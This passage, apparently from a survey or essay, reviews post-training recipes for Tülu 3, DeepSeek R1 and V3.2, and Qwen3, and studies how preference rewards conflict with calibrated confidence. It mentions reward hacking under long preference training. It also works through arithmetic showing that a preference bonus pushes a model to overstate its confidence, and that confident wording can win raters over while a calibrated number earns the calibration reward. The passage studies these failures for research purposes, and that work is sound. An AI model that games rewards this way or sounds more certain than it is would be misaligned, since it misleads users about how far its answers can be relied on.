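Published recipes mostly use routing and separate stages. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues first trained on examples, then on preferences, and finally on verifiable rewards. They tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward in the last stage, but found that the verifier's reward alone worked better.

DeepSeek put R1's main correctness training before its preference training. In the last round of reinforcement learning, it used rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts and reward models for general prompts. It applied the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

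The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a final stage of post-training that covers more than 20 kinds of task. Depending on the task, the reward comes from rules, from a model that compares the answer with a reference, or from a model trained on human preferences. After the last two stages, Qwen3-32B was more versatile but did worse on AIME 2024 and competitive programming. Its developers accepted the loss, in effect choosing a different point on the Pareto front.

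*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in one stage of reinforcement learning, to avoid later stages undoing what the model learned in earlier ones. Reasoning and agent tasks use rule-based rewards, with additional terms for length and language. For general tasks, a model scores responses using a separate rubric for each prompt. None of these four recipes lists a score for stated probabilities among its rewards.

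### Preference against honest doubt

Whether preference and calibration conflict depends on how people react to hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that raters in preference datasets used for post-training were biased against answers that express uncertainty. This fits Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models favour high confidence ratings.

Hedging can nevertheless help people who dislike it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was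 not statistically significant.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers when they come with ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who compares two replies for a few seconds never experiences that benefit, so the rater's choice doesn't reflect it.

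One solution is to ask a listener whether it accepts an answer, then compare that judgement with whether the answer is right. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had one model, the speaker, answer trivia questions and another, the listener, decide whether to accept each answer based on how it sounded. They trained the speaker on preference pairs that favour right answers the listener accepts and wrong answers it rejects. The speaker learned to give details and sound authoritative when it was probably right, and to hedge or abstain when it was probably wrong. Human listeners then accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, while accepting right ones as often as before.

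LACIE's signal is coarser than a proper scoring rule. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one count equally, the speaker does best by sounding convincing whenever its chance of being right is above one half, so it should sound as convincing at 55% as at 95%.

LACIE combines correctness with a simulated listener's acceptance, VARL combines a verifier with demonstrations, and RLCR combines correctness with calibration. None of them trains on human preference, correctness and calibrated probability together. Simple arithmetic shows one difficulty in doing so. Suppose a developer adds a preference bonus of b × c to the RLCR reward, because raters like a higher stated confidence c. The expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right becomes

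p² − (c − p)² + bc,

which is highest at c = p + b/2. With b = 0.2, a model that is 70% sure does best by claiming 80%. A gate reduces the distortion without removing it. If only right answers earn the bonus, its expected value is pbc, and the best claim is 77%.

The developer can avoid this by removing the stated probability before the reward model scores the reply, as one of Leng and colleagues' methods does, and by training the probability only on the calibration reward. The probability would then no longer raise the preference score, but the words around it still could. A reply that says "definitely A" and then gives a probability of 70% would get a higher preference score for the confident tone that raters favor, and the full calibration reward for its probability.
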